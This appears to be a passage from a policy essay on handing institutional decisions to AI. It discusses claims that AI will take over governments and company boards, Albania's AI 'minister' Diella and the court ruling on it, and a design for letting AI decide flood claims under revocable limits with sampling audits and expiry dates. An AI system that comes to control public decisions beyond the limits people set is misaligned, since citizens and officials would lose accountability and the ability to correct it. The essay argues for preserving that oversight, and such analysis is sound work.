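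Others expect AI to take over whether or not it should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly control governments and companies. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, and he urges them to reject this consensus. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome.

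Martin Petrin, a scholar of company law, predicts that AI will replace company boards. Replacing decision-makers with AI is more plausible in companies than in councils, because profit gives shareholders a rough measure of success. But directors also choose how much risk to take and how to treat employees, and profit does not settle those choices. Legislatures would also have to change the law, since Australia, Delaware and the UK require human directors. Even Samruk-Kazyna, which says it gave the AI system SKAI a vote, kept seven people on its board. If Petrin's prediction came true, that would not show that the companies were better run or that anyone could hold them to account.

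### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's public services website. According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature*, Rama said it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free". His main argument for letting AI decide was that it would be more honest than officials.

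Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, according to the German broadcaster DW, so the president's decree did not appoint Diella. The decree's second article instead made Rama legally responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", which the president's office described as a specific function of the prime minister, as Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports.

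Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, so the decrees remain in force. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's statement that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) describes the full reasons, which the court published a month later. The court regards Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement, not an office-holder or a ministry, and holds that the constitutional rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down.

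The court held that it could not review the provisions in this kind of case and that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers, so its ruling is not an endorsement of government by AI. The ruling also leaves open who decides tenders in practice. If officials always accept Diella's ranking of the bids, Diella could determine who wins while legally remaining an instrument.

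Rama's formal responsibility means little unless outsiders can find out how Diella works. DW reports that the government had given no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision. BiEPAG (2025), a policy group that studies the Balkans, complained that no independent watchdog could scrutinise the system and warned that corruption could continue behind a façade of innovation. For instance, an official who wanted to favour a company could write the tender criteria to suit it before any bids reached Diella.

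### Letting AI decide within limits

A governing body could instead let AI make some decisions within limits that it sets, reviews and can revoke. For the flood claims, the ministry would first need a statute that allowed this, like the one that lets computers decide British benefit claims. The minister would decide who qualifies and how much they receive. The system could approve ordinary claims below a fixed sum and pass all others, including any it would refuse, to an official. Refusals would go to an official because a farmer who is wrongly refused could lose the farm, which is a greater harm than the public losing a little money on a wrongful payment.

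Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association and might reflect other features of those experiments. The arrangement also gives farmers someone to question, because the minister answers for the limits and for leaving the system in place. The statute should also require the ministry to publish how the system works, as Diella shows.

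Officials can review an AI that judges better than they do if they can check its results. For example, an inspector can visit a random sample of farms and compare the damage with the payments. If 3% of the payments are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment. The minister should decide in advance at what error rate to suspend the AI, because once the ministry depends on it, it will be tempting to excuse a bad month.

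In practice, the ministry can revoke the system's authority only if it can manage without the system. Officials could keep deciding one claim in twenty by hand, which would preserve their skills and give the ministry something to compare the AI with. The statute could also make the system's authority expire every two years unless the minister renews it, so that someone is accountable for the decision to continue. Without an expiry date, the system's limits are likely to grow, since each good year gives officials a reason to raise the sum it can approve.

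This works less well for the library policy. The council could tell an AI to save £400,000 while keeping every resident within three miles of a library, and let it choose any plan that qualifies. But several plans might qualify, each leaving different people worse off, and no sample of results would show whether the AI had picked the right one. The council could add limits until only one plan was left, but by then it would have made the decision itself.
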